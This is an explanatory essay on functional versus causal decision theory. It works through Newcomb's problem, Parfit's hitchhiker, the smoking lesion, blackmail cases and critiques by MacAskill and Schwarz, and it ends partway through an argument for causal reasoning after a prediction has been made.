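# Functional versus causal decision theory: the best rule to have in advance, and the best choice for an agent's own future

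## What the two theories tell an agent to do, and when a choice is judged

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. Causal decision theory (CDT) is one of the two standard theories in philosophy. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a newer rival, functional decision theory (FDT), as a replacement for both. In most of life, CDT and FDT lead to the same choice. They recommend different choices when something matches an agent's choice without being caused by it. The usual example is a person who has predicted the choice and already acted on the prediction.

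In such cases, an agent can ask before the forecast which way of choosing would be best to have, or ask afterwards which of its remaining options will leave it better off. The answers can differ, and much of the argument between the two theories is about how to interpret that difference.

### Expected utility, and three ways to work it out

Both theories rest on expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it is if the agent performs the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* has a formula for this which, for an act A and the possible states of the world S, comes to:

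EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(S and A)

The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 5 to her if she has not studied and 1 if she has; failing is worth −2 if she has not studied and −8 if she has. She should study, even though she would rather not have studied whether she passes or fails, because studying raises her chance of passing from 20% to 90%. The expected value of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, while that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

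The theories differ in what the "if" in the formula means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the other standard theory, it means ordinary conditional probability, the probability of the state given that the agent performs the act. An EDT agent therefore chooses the act it would most like to learn it had performed. In CDT, the "if" is causal. A CDT agent chooses the act whose effects have the highest expected utility, given what it now knows, and it holds fixed the probability of anything the act cannot influence.

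For the student this makes no difference, since studying is both a sign of passing and a cause of it. The two readings give different advice when an act is only a sign. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. In the textbook chapter's version, smoking is worth 1, cancer costs 10, and the chance of cancer is 80% for smokers and 20% for non-smokers. An EDT agent uses these conditional probabilities to value smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it abstains. A CDT agent reasons that it already has the gene or lacks it, and that smoking adds 1 in either case, so it smokes. Many people find the CDT agent's reasoning plainly better here, though some defenders of EDT argue that their theory, properly applied, permits smoking too.

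On a third reading, FDT's, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output. The output is whatever the procedure arrives at in a given situation, as 12 is a calculator's output for 7 + 5. A gene doesn't carry out the agent's reasoning, so whether the agent has the gene doesn't depend on the output, and an FDT agent smokes, as a CDT agent does. FDT and CDT disagree when the agent's reasoning has been accurately forecast, because FDT treats the forecast as depending on the output.

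### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The clear one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the agent's choice. She put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing, and the contents will not change. The agent knows all this, and also knows that she is right 99% of the time, the figure Yudkowsky and Soares use. The calculations below assume that she is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers. Dollars stand for utility, and the agent wants nothing else.

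| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take first the standpoint of an agent whom the predictor has not yet studied, and who can settle now how it will choose. A settled plan to one-box meets a correct forecast 99 times in 100 and a mistaken one once, and so does a settled plan to two-box:

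- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

This result holds even if the predictor is much less accurate. If she is right with probability p, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxing is worth more whenever p is above 50.05%. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider a predictor who is right only 75% of the time. One-boxing is then worth $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The threshold is so low because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum in the clear one. If the prize were $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time for one-boxing to be worth more.

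A causal theorist accepts this calculation. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) imagines an agent that can make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examines the agent. A CDT agent with that power should resolve to take one box, because the resolution will cause the predictor to put the million in. He writes that all decision theories agree on this point.

Now move to the time after the prediction. The opaque box is full or empty, and the agent does not know which. Let q be the probability that it is full:

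- One-boxing: q × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. It "dominates" one-boxing, meaning it gives the better result in every possible state of the boxes. The textbook chapter illustrates this with a friend who helped fill the boxes and will signal which choice would leave you richer. She will signal that you should take both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. Since you know her advice before she gives it, you might as well take both boxes even without such a friend.

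An EDT agent does not use a single q. It puts the chance of a full box at 99% if it one-boxes and 1% if it two-boxes, arrives at $990,000 and $11,000 again, and takes one box. These figures match the advance sum, but the EDT agent's calculation is based on what its act would indicate about the box, while the advance sum is based on what a plan would earn. The agreement lasts only while the opaque box stays shut. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent who can see the million takes both boxes, since it can learn nothing more about the contents from its choice, whereas an FDT agent still leaves the $1,000 behind.

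### Judging a plan and judging an act

Both calculations are correct. The next table compares the expected takings of two agents. The predictor has most likely predicted that the first agent will take one box, so the opaque box is full with probability 99%. She has most likely predicted that the second will take both boxes, so for that agent the probability is 1%.

| | Opaque box 99% likely to be full | Opaque box 1% likely to be full |
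|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Take both boxes | $991,000 | $11,000 |

An agent planning in advance compares the top left entry, $990,000, with the bottom right one, $11,000, because the predictor's forecast will tend to match the plan. A CDT agent at the moment of choice compares the two entries within a column. It may not know which column it is in, but taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more in either column.

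The highest figure, $991,000, goes to an agent who looked like a one-boxer to the predictor and then took both boxes. Nobody can count on getting it by planning to, since a predictor who is right 99% of the time would usually detect the plan. The CDT agent at the boxes takes both without relying on such a plan. It holds only that if the million is there, the extra $1,000 is there too, and that leaving the $1,000 behind gains nothing.

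A *policy* is a plan that says what to do in each situation the agent might face. A policy is *ex ante optimal* if it has the highest expected utility when judged from a stated earlier point, before the agent learns which situation it is in. Cooper and colleagues describe this standpoint as asking what the agent would have wanted to commit to at some earlier time, which may be hypothetical. The earlier point needs to be stated because the best policy can change with it, and which point should count is in dispute. In Newcomb's problem with the opaque box shut, there is only one situation to plan for, so "one-boxing" names both the policy and the act, and it is easy to mistake a judgment about one for a judgment about the other.

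A causal theorist can judge a disposition separately from the act it produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a position on which a rational person should cultivate a disposition to one-box before meeting the predictor, although one-boxing itself remains irrational. On this view, someone who reaches the boxes without that disposition may have prepared badly, but taking both boxes is now the rational choice. This position is coherent, so the higher expected payoff of one-boxing, calculated in advance, does not by itself refute CDT. The argument from "one-boxing is the best policy to have had" to "the agent should now take one box" needs a further premise linking the merit of an act to the merit of the policy behind it, which defenders of FDT accept and causal theorists do not.

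### Where the theories came from

The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in 1969. Nozick presented it as a conflict between the principle of taking the dominant act and the principle of maximising expected utility, which he calculated with conditional probabilities. He favoured taking both boxes, though in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes he doubted that he had fully understood the problem. In a 1972 letter to David Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested replacing the conditional probability with the probability of a statement such as "if I were to take one box, the prediction would have been one-boxing". The act does not cause the prediction, so this statement is exactly as probable as "if I were to take both boxes, the prediction would have been one-boxing". Expected utility then favours two-boxing too,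 and the two principles no longer conflict. Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978 and distinguished causal from evidential decision theory. Lewis published his own version in 1981. It averages over hypotheses about how what an agent cares about depends causally on its present acts, so the acts being judged are those still open when the agent chooses.

Philosophers, including David Gauthier in 1989, had also written about the advance standpoint, but FDT traces back to LessWrong, an online forum where Wei Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009. Dai asked readers to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, choosing what to return for a given input, and to consider what would follow wherever that algorithm runs. The algorithm does not explicitly revise its probabilities when it receives an input. Others later called the proposal "updateless decision theory",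 and "updateless" now describes any approach that judges a choice by the policy it belongs to, from a viewpoint that ignores some of what the agent now knows. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory of 2010 started from the causal diagrams that causal theorists already used and added the abstract computation that an agent carries out, so that a forecast of the agent and the agent's own act could both depend on it. FDT followed in 2017. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly describe an FDT agent as choosing among acts, but they prefer a version in which it chooses among policies.

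### An agent that learns of FDT late

The sums above don't specify when the agent learns about FDT or whose gains it counts. Suppose the predictor studies an agent on Tuesday and fills the boxes that night. On Wednesday the agent, which has always reasoned causally, reads the case for FDT, checks the advance sum and finds no error. On Thursday it stands in front of the boxes.

Suppose also that the agent has *future-directed self-interest*, meaning that it cares only about what happens from now on to the particular individual making the choice. It does not care how well agents of its type do overall, what happens to any copy of itself, or how it would have fared if the predictor had expected something different. In the advance sum, getting the opaque box filled counts as a benefit of the one-boxing policy. By Thursday the box is already either filled or empty, and the only money that the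 agent's act can still cause it to gain or lose is the $1,000 in the clear box.

Suppose one rule is best to have in advance, and an agent who cares only about its own future learns this later. A causal theorist will say that the agent has no reason to follow the rule, at least for the boxes in front of it. A defender of FDT can reply that the predictor was forecasting Thursday's choice, and that a good forecast would have allowed for what the agent read on Wednesday. If the predictor really is right 99% of the time about agents like this one, then most of those who are persuaded by FDT on Wednesday and act on it will find the million in the box. The causal theorist can accept that statistic and still deny that the change of mind put the money there.

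## The case for FDT as the best rule to have

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with the causal theorist that nothing an agent does on Thursday puts the million in the box. An FDT agent that understands modern physics knows that information cannot travel backwards in time. But they dispute that an agent should consider only what its act will cause. They hold that a forecast can depend on a choice without being caused by it, and that agents who ignore this dependence end up poorer than they need to be.

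### Subjunctive dependence

Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are each working out 6288 + 1048. Their designs may differ, and neither affects the other, but if both work, they will both show 7336. Someone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure what the other shows, though not certain, since a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit or she may have misread the number.

When two physical systems compute the same function in this way, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. A function is a rule that gives one answer for each input, as addition does. If 6288 + 1048 had a different sum, both screens would show that sum instead. Calculators would agree even if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, on different sides of the universe, so the agreement doesn't require the shared history that any two calculators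 on Earth have.

Suppose a scribe in Paris writes down whatever her calculator shows. What she writes depends causally on the calculator, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. A coincidental similarity is not subjunctive dependence. If her calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if she had bought a green one.

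To work out what an agent will choose, a predictor needs some representation of the agent, such as a mental picture, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. If the representation is accurate, her working and the agent's own deliberation are like the two calculators. Lewis (1979) had already called simulation the prime example of a predictive process. He wrote that one could predict whether he himself would take his thousand by making a replica of him, putting it in a replica of his predicament and seeing what it does. A cruder representation weakens the dependence without removing it. The timing does not matter either. Soares and Levinstein (2017) point out in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the predictor may have finished her work before the agent was born.

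### The two formulas

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT's rule as

CDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

and FDT's rule as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmax over a of E(V | do("FDT(P, G, x)" = a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- P is the set of probabilities that the agent gives to the ways the world might be.
- G is a graph, a diagram whose arrows show what depends on what. In CDT's graph the arrows stand for causes. FDT's graph also has arrows that run from the result of a computation to whatever depends on it.
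- x is what the agent has observed, such as the contents of a transparent box.
- a is one of the acts open to the agent, and "argmax over a" means "try each act and return the one that makes the following expression largest".
- V is the utility of the outcome, and E(V | …) is its expected value under whatever comes after the bar.
- do(…) is an operation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised for reasoning about causes. To apply do(Act = a), the agent sets the variable "Act" to a in its model of the world, recalculates everything downstream of it along the arrows, and leaves the rest alone.
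- Obs = x limits the calculation to the possibilities in which the agent observes x.

The expression in quotation marks is a variable in the agent's model that stands for whatever the procedure returns for these inputs. (Yudkowsky and Soares underline the inputs instead of using quotation marks.) The agent can reason about this variable before knowing its value, much as you can reason about the answer to a sum you haven't finished.

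The formulas differ in what the agent imagines changing. A CDT agent imagines changing its physical act. No causal arrow leads from the act to an earlier forecast, so the forecast stays the same. An FDT agent follows Soares and Levinstein's slogan, "Intervene on the algorithm, not on the action." It imagines changing the output of its procedure, and arrows lead from that output to both the act and the forecast.

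They also differ in how the agent uses its observation, x. A CDT agent conditions on x, so it discards every possibility that x rules out. An FDT agent does not condition on x, so its sum still includes those possibilities. In its formula, x appears only in the name of the variable, where it specifies which output the agent is choosing, such as the one for a full box or the one for an empty box.

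The formulas for FDT, CDT and EDT all give the same answer if the act itself causes every correlation between the act and the rest of the world.

FDT's formula requires an agent to ask what would happen if its decision procedure returned something else. This may be logically impossible, because a function can only return what it does return. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for answering such questions. They assume that someone gives the agent a correct graph, and they describe working out such graphs from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory.

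Soares defends FDT's use of impossible suppositions in an exchange published by MIRI, the research institute where he and Yudkowsky worked. He argues that a deterministic agent comparing several acts will perform only one of them, so the futures it imagines for the others are also impossible, given a complete enough description of the world. A CDT agent facing a perfect predictor has to imagine her making a mistake. Soares concludes that the question is which impossibilities an agent should imagine. This is a good answer to the objection that only FDT deals in impossibilities, but FDT still has shakier foundations than CDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge. Pearl has explained how to find causal arrows by experiment, and nobody has done the same for the logical arrows that FDT uses.

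### Twins, smokers and a hitchhiker

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its psychological twin sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Both know that they reason in the same way. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

A CDT agent defects because its choice has no effect in the other room and defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does. The twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An FDT agent treats the two choices as outputs of one procedure. It cooperates because it gets $1,000,000 if the procedure returns "cooperate" for both of them, and only $1,000 if it returns "defect". The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin in the predictor's place, and Lewis argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.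 An EDT agent also cooperates, because its own cooperation is evidence that the twin will cooperate.

FDT and EDT recommend different choices in the smoking lesion, a variant of the gene example. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, a lesion makes people love smoking and raises their chance of fatal cancer from 1% to 99%. Smoking is worth $1,000 and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. In their model, everyone with the lesion smokes and no one else does, so an EDT agent values smoking at $11,000 and abstaining at $990,000. It therefore abstains. A CDT agent smokes, as it did in the gene example.

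An FDT agent smokes too, though its calculation is a little odd. The lesion changes what the agent likes, so agents with and without the lesion run the procedure on different inputs, and neither knows whether it has the lesion. Let p be the chance that the agent has it. When the agent considers what to return on the inputs of someone who likes smoking, the output controls its act only if it has the lesion. Changing the output doesn't change p, so the expected value of smoking is p × $1,000 higher than that of not smoking.

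Yudkowsky and Soares call this problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. It requires agents who don't know their own desires. And if everybody reasoned as the EDT agent does, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that deterred the agent from smoking would disappear.

They prefer a puzzle about a letter. An agent has heard that its house may have termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. A predictor who never lies finds out whether it does, forecasts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000, and sends the letter only if there are no termites and the agent will pay, or there are termites and it won't. The letter explains all this. An EDT agent that receives the letter pays, because paying would be proof that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse. Whether an agent would pay affects when the letter comes, but not whether the house has termites.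 If the chance of termites is t, a procedure that pays therefore loses $1,000,000 with probability t and $1,000 the rest of the time, while one that refuses loses only the $1,000,000 with probability t.

In both of these cases an FDT agent acts like a CDT agent. It acts differently from both CDT and EDT agents in Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and death would cost it the equivalent of $1,000,000. A driver offers to take it to the city if it will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't enforce the bargain, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy.

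Once in the city, a CDT agent conditions on having arrived. Paying costs $1,000 and not paying costs nothing, so it doesn't pay. An EDT agent reasons in much the same way. If these agents can foresee this, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will almost always leave them behind. An FDT agent in the city does not condition on having arrived. It asks what its procedure should return on arrival, and the driver's judgement in the desert depends on that. If she is equally reliable about those who will pay and those who won't, the expected losses are:

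- Pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990
- Don't pay: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

The agent pays, even though it is already safe.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that this is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent, where the predictor fills the second box only if she expects the agent, on seeing it full, to leave the $1,000 behind. FDT's expected values are then $990,010 for leaving the $1,000 and $11,000 for taking it, the same $979,010 gap as in the desert. Many people think that the hitchhiker should pay but that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute the difference to framing, since one story involves the vivid prospect of death in the desert and the other involves spare cash. They suggest that gratitude to the driver may also affect the judgement. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay *because* the driver is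 owed the money has not yet agreed with FDT.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | Take one box | Take one box |
| Twin prisoner's dilemma | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Termite letter | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, in the city | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Binding, and doing without it

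Gibbard and Harper argued that a rational agent cannot consistently take one box and smoke. In both problems, something the agent cannot influence determines whether it gets the $1,000,000, and the agent then accepts or declines a sure $1,000. Declining the $1,000 to improve the chances of getting the $1,000,000 looks like the same mistake in both.

Yudkowsky answers by imagining a CDT agent that is offered two ways to commit itself in advance. The first would commit it to taking one box, starting before the predictor makes her forecast. The second would commit it to not smoking, starting before the cancer spreads. The agent would readily accept the first, and should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it, the amount by which it raises the agent's expected winnings. It would pay nothing for the second, which would deprive it of the pleasure of smoking without improving its health. So even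 by CDT's standards, a predictor differs from a lesion.

This answers the argument that one-boxing must be irrational because it resembles giving up smoking to avoid a lesion. But the causal theorist can explain the difference by what binding oneself in advance causes in each case, and that explanation doesn't support one-boxing by an agent who reaches the boxes unbound.

Yudkowsky and Soares try to close this gap by adding the principle that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though you had. Binding takes foresight and often money, and an agent may not learn of the predictor in time. An FDT agent doesn't need to bind itself. When it reaches the boxes, it works out which output would be best, taking into account that the forecast depends on that output. When an accurate predictor studied the agent, she was working out the result of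 this same calculation. The agent can therefore settle on the best predisposition at the moment of choice, and the forecast will already match it.

A blackmail case shows that such an agent is not simply stubborn. A blackmailer has a program that, once started, will publish something that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 unless the agent pays her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. A CDT agent that finds the program running pays, though it would have paid to bind itself to refuse if it had had the chance before she made her prediction. An FDT agent's answer depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. If this happens 0.09% of the time, being a refuser costs $900 on average and being a payer costs $1,000, so the agent refuses even when the program is already running. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it pays.

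People may find this hard to do. In the exchange that MIRI published, Soares allows that someone facing two full boxes might feel the pull of the extra $1,000 too strongly, and he compares this to lacking the will to do what is morally right. He says he needs no mental ritual and can just decide to take one box. The difficulty matters because a predictor forecasts what people do, so someone who admires FDT but would give in and take both boxes will probably find the second one empty.

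Yudkowsky and Soares give two further arguments for FDT. First, FDT agents never expect to lose by learning something, whereas an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, since it takes one box when it can't see the contents and both when it can. Second, they expect a correct theory to endorse its own use, but CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT for future problems if it can. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that CDT gives this advice and see nothing irrational in it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both arguments get their force from the simpler point that FDT agents end up with more.

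### "Why aren't you rich?"

Philosophers have argued about that claim since the 1970s, when most one-boxers defended EDT. One-boxers leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, so one-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so rational. Gibbard and Harper replied that a good predictor of behaviour who rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. Lewis also argued, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, that the riches were reserved for the irrational.

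Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Chloe protests that Erica had more money in front of her. This point is central to the causal theorist's reply that one-boxers do better on average only because more of them face a full box.

Irrationality can be an advantage. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, a post about Parfit's arguments against Gauthier, describes an evil demon who scans people's brains and tortures anyone whose rational capacities exceed some minimum. Nobody would conclude that it is rational to reason badly. Yet Lewis found that the causal theorist can't simply turn the taunt against EDT. He imagined a predictor who enriches people for choosing against EDT, and showed that the story contradicts itself. Once the predictor has convincingly announced in advance that she rewards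 an act, choosing that act is the best news an agent could get about itself, so EDT recommends it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem can reward a bad theory. Their example is a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet, and a predictor who enriches everyone who follows it. We already know this rule is bad, because it gives poor results almost everywhere else. Similarly, EDT's trouble with the lesion and letter cases gave causal theorists some independent reason to call one-boxing irrational. But FDT gives what causal theorists regard as the right answer in those cases, so dismissing its success in Newcomb's problem as a reward for irrationality assumes that one-boxing is irrational, which is the point at issue.

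They add that the alphabet problem, unlike Newcomb's, is unfair. They call a problem fair if the outcome depends only on the agent's actual or predicted behaviour in that problem. The alphabet predictor looks at how an agent decides, whereas Newcomb's predictor considers only whether the agent will take one box. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whether they follow CDT, FDT or a whim. It would also be unfair for a predictor to scan an agent's brain and penalise it for following CDT, or to pay people in one problem for what they would do in another.

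The fairness condition answers the complaint that the predictor is biased against a theory, but not Chloe's complaint that there was no million to be had by the time she chose. Bales concludes in *Richness and rationality* that the argument from riches does not settle whether CDT is adequate.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that dominance can't settle the dispute either, because each theory has its own version of it. A CDT agent compares its options by holding the contents of the boxes fixed while varying the act, and on that comparison taking both boxes dominates. If you instead hold fixed the match between forecast and choice, switching from one box to two makes you worse off.

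### What "best" means

The claim for FDT is that in every fair problem, an agent with accurate beliefs who follows FDT can expect at least as much utility as an agent who follows any rival theory. In Newcomb's problem, each agent in this comparison meets a predictor who has studied that agent, so the FDT agent usually has a full box and the CDT agent an empty one. This difference counts in FDT's favour in the comparison.

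Yudkowsky and Soares argue for the claim from cases rather than proving it. They report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They conclude, "We do not yet know whether FDT is optimal among decision theories", and add that they can't yet define optimality formally.

Yudkowsky and Soares lack a precise definition of fairness. Suppose that I own a copy of an FDT agent, and I penalise anyone who does what the copy does. The penalty depends only on acts, yet an FDT agent always loses, while a CDT agent may win. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this is intuitively unfair, and that the FDT agent's results should be compared with those of a CDT agent penalised for doing what its own copy does. But they have no general way to find such a counterpart for every problem. Without one, there is a risk of declaring a problem unfair because FDT does badly in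 it.

William MacAskill raises a broader version of this worry in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He finds several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, including how well an agent does over time, how well it does if it meets the same problem repeatedly, and how well it would do in other possible worlds. Which theory does best over a lifetime depends on what the world is like. Yudkowsky and Soares ask which theory you would want a beloved daughter to follow, and MacAskill answers that if people burned FDT's followers at the stake, he would hope she followed something else. He thinks it doesn't help to say that FDT gets more *expected* utility in Newcomb's problem, because causal theorists, who calculate expected utility differently, say the same of two-boxing.

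Abram Demski, who works on the same family of theories, proposes a sharper measure in a comment on MacAskill's critique. He counts a policy as best if it is optimal ex ante, meaning as judged before the agent observes anything. Updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT that grew out of Wei Dai's post, is optimal in this sense for problems in which a single agent takes actions and makes observations in some order. MacAskill objects that an agent who used to think it preferred avocado sandwiches, but has since learned that it prefers hummus, should not act on its earlier opinion. Demski replies that the policy "choose whichever I turn out to like" beats "choose avocado" even by the agent's earlier probabilities.

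Demski's measure is clear, and the result holds for the problems it covers. But the result is nearly true by definition, since no rule can score higher on advance value than one that picks the policy with the highest advance value. The result also doesn't extend to problems with several agents, or to agents who are uncertain about logical facts such as what their own procedure will return. FDT was designed to deal with that kind of uncertainty.

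### Whether two systems run the same algorithm

FDT's formula also needs a graph that shows which events depend on the agent's procedure, and MacAskill doubts that there are facts about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours, except that it puts a minus sign in front of every answer where ours has none and leaves the sign off wherever ours has one. Perhaps the minus sign means the same thing there as here, and the foreign machine works out each answer and then negates it. Or perhaps people there write positive numbers with the sign and negative numbers without it, and the two machines do the same thing. MacAskill thinks that we can interpret the two physical processes either way, and that no further fact makes one description right.

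If so, then even when a predictor fully simulates an agent, it is a matter of interpretation whether the predictor has run the agent's algorithm. FDT recommends taking one box on one interpretation and two boxes on another. If the standard for running the same algorithm allows enough relabeling, some part of the US economy might also count as running the agent's algorithm, and the agent would then have to imagine the economy changing along with its choice of box.

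The objection is to how FDT is defined. In the earlier version of *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares conceded that FDT needs an account of when two algorithms are similar, and that nobody had a full one. The journal version (Levinstein and Soares 2020) still explains subjunctive dependence as a relation between implementations of the same mathematical function.

MacAskill adds that many predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, a predictor who knows only the agent's nationality can do better than chance. On the most natural reading of FDT, this is mere correlation, so the agent should take both boxes. He also imagines starting with a simple physical process that fixes the contents of the box and gradually making it more like a mind that predicts. At some point a tiny change will switch FDT's advice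 from taking both boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that such a small change could make that difference.

A reply from 2026, called pragmatic FDT, gives up the search for a fact about sameness. It asks instead whether the agent can find a match between its own decision process and something else in the world, and profit from it. Two processes match if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one turns it into the other. The agent proceeds in four steps:

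1. It works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth. This is the baseline.
2. It searches for parts of the world that probably match its own decision process.
3. For each candidate, it finds the way of choosing that would be best if the matching process chose in the same way. It weights the result by the probability that the match is real, and assumes for the remaining probability that the world behaves as CDT says.
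4. It adopts the best of these ways of choosing if that beats the baseline, and otherwise does what CDT recommends.

An agent facing Newcomb's boxes reasons causally and gives a 1% chance that the opaque box is full. Its baseline is to take both boxes, which has an expected value of $11,000. If it also thinks there is a 10% chance that the predictor simulated it, the calculation changes. Taking one box is worth $990,000 if the predictor did simulate it, and 1% of $1,000,000, or $10,000, if she didn't. The expected value of taking one box is therefore 0.1 × $990,000 + 0.9 × $10,000 = $108,000, which is more than the baseline, so the agent takes one box.

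The search in step two relies on ordinary methods. Two copies of a program on different machines behave the same way unless the hardware interferes. If an agent can't see inside one of the processes it is comparing, it can give both many inputs and look for one on which their outputs differ. Randomised trials can help show whether a predictor with a good record is responding to people's reasoning or only to a trait correlated with it.

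This approach resolves the puzzle of the foreign calculator, which matches ours once we add or remove a minus sign, whatever its makers intended. The approach excludes the US economy because nobody has found a match there that an agent could use. An agent whose predictor relies on nationality takes both boxes, so MacAskill's result still holds for pragmatic FDT in that case. The sudden flip in advice also looks less strange. With the figures above, it happens when the probability of a match passes about 0.1%, and any theory based on expected utility has such thresholds.

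In exchange, the theory loses some generality. Agents with different skill at finding matches will make different choices in the same situation, and each will choose correctly by its own standards. A predictor can also defeat the method, for instance by rewarding an agent for picking its second-best option. In step three, the agent values each way of choosing as if adopting it would also determine what the matching process does, even when that process finished running yesterday. A causal theorist will deny that adopting it can have this effect, which is the same disagreement that divided the two sides from the start.

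## The case for causal reasoning once an agent learns of FDT

A critic can accept that FDT was the best rule to have before the forecast and still reject it as a guide once someone is standing in front of the boxes. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) argues this with a case of blackmail. You have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, though she can be wrong. You are certain you will never be in a similar position again, so refusing would not deter future blackmailers. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom approach people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" once the demand has arrived.

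Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, admits that this isn't much of an objection. He finds it absurd to refuse, while they find it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. To get further, a critic needs an argument that starts from what the agent itself cares about.

### The argument in steps

The agent who read about FDT on Wednesday, a day after the predictor studied it, gives the critic such a starting point. Parts of the argument appear in the work of several critics, and the version below is a reconstruction:

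1. The agent cares only about its own utility from now on.
2. It learns of FDT at a certain time, when predictors have already forecast some of its choices and acted on those forecasts.
3. Nothing the agent does after that time can change those forecasts, or what the predictors did because of them.
4. Wherever FDT and CDT give different advice about how to respond to those forecasts, following FDT can only cost the agent utility.
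5. An agent should perform whichever act, among those still open to it, best serves what it cares about.
6. So, where those forecasts are concerned, the agent should choose by the causal effects of its acts.

The first two premises describe the agent without claiming that agents ought to be this way. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), says that decision theory generally assumes self-interest, and Schwarz stipulates in his version of Newcomb's problem that people want only to get as much money as they can. Premise 1 is narrower than ordinary selfishness because it also excludes concern for how the agent would have fared if the predictor had expected something else.

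The argument for causal reasoning does not depend on learning of FDT late. Someone who has known the theory since childhood could use the same argument about any forecast of her behavior that has already been made. Late discovery mainly makes it clear that the agent never bound itself to take one box before the predictor studied it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept premise 3, as causal theorists do. Schwarz supports premise 4 by comparing people who face the same situation. Among people who have received the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Among people who can see a million dollars in the second box, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more, and the same is true among people who can see that the box is empty. Schwarz thinks the better theory is the one that gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came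 about. He adds that he can't prove this is the right test.

In some problems, neither act is better in every possible state. Premise 4 then holds only in expectation, because a CDT agent by definition takes the act with the highest expected utility, calculated with the forecast held fixed. The premise is therefore close to trivial if "cost" means a loss relative to that calculation. A defender of FDT will object to defining cost this way.

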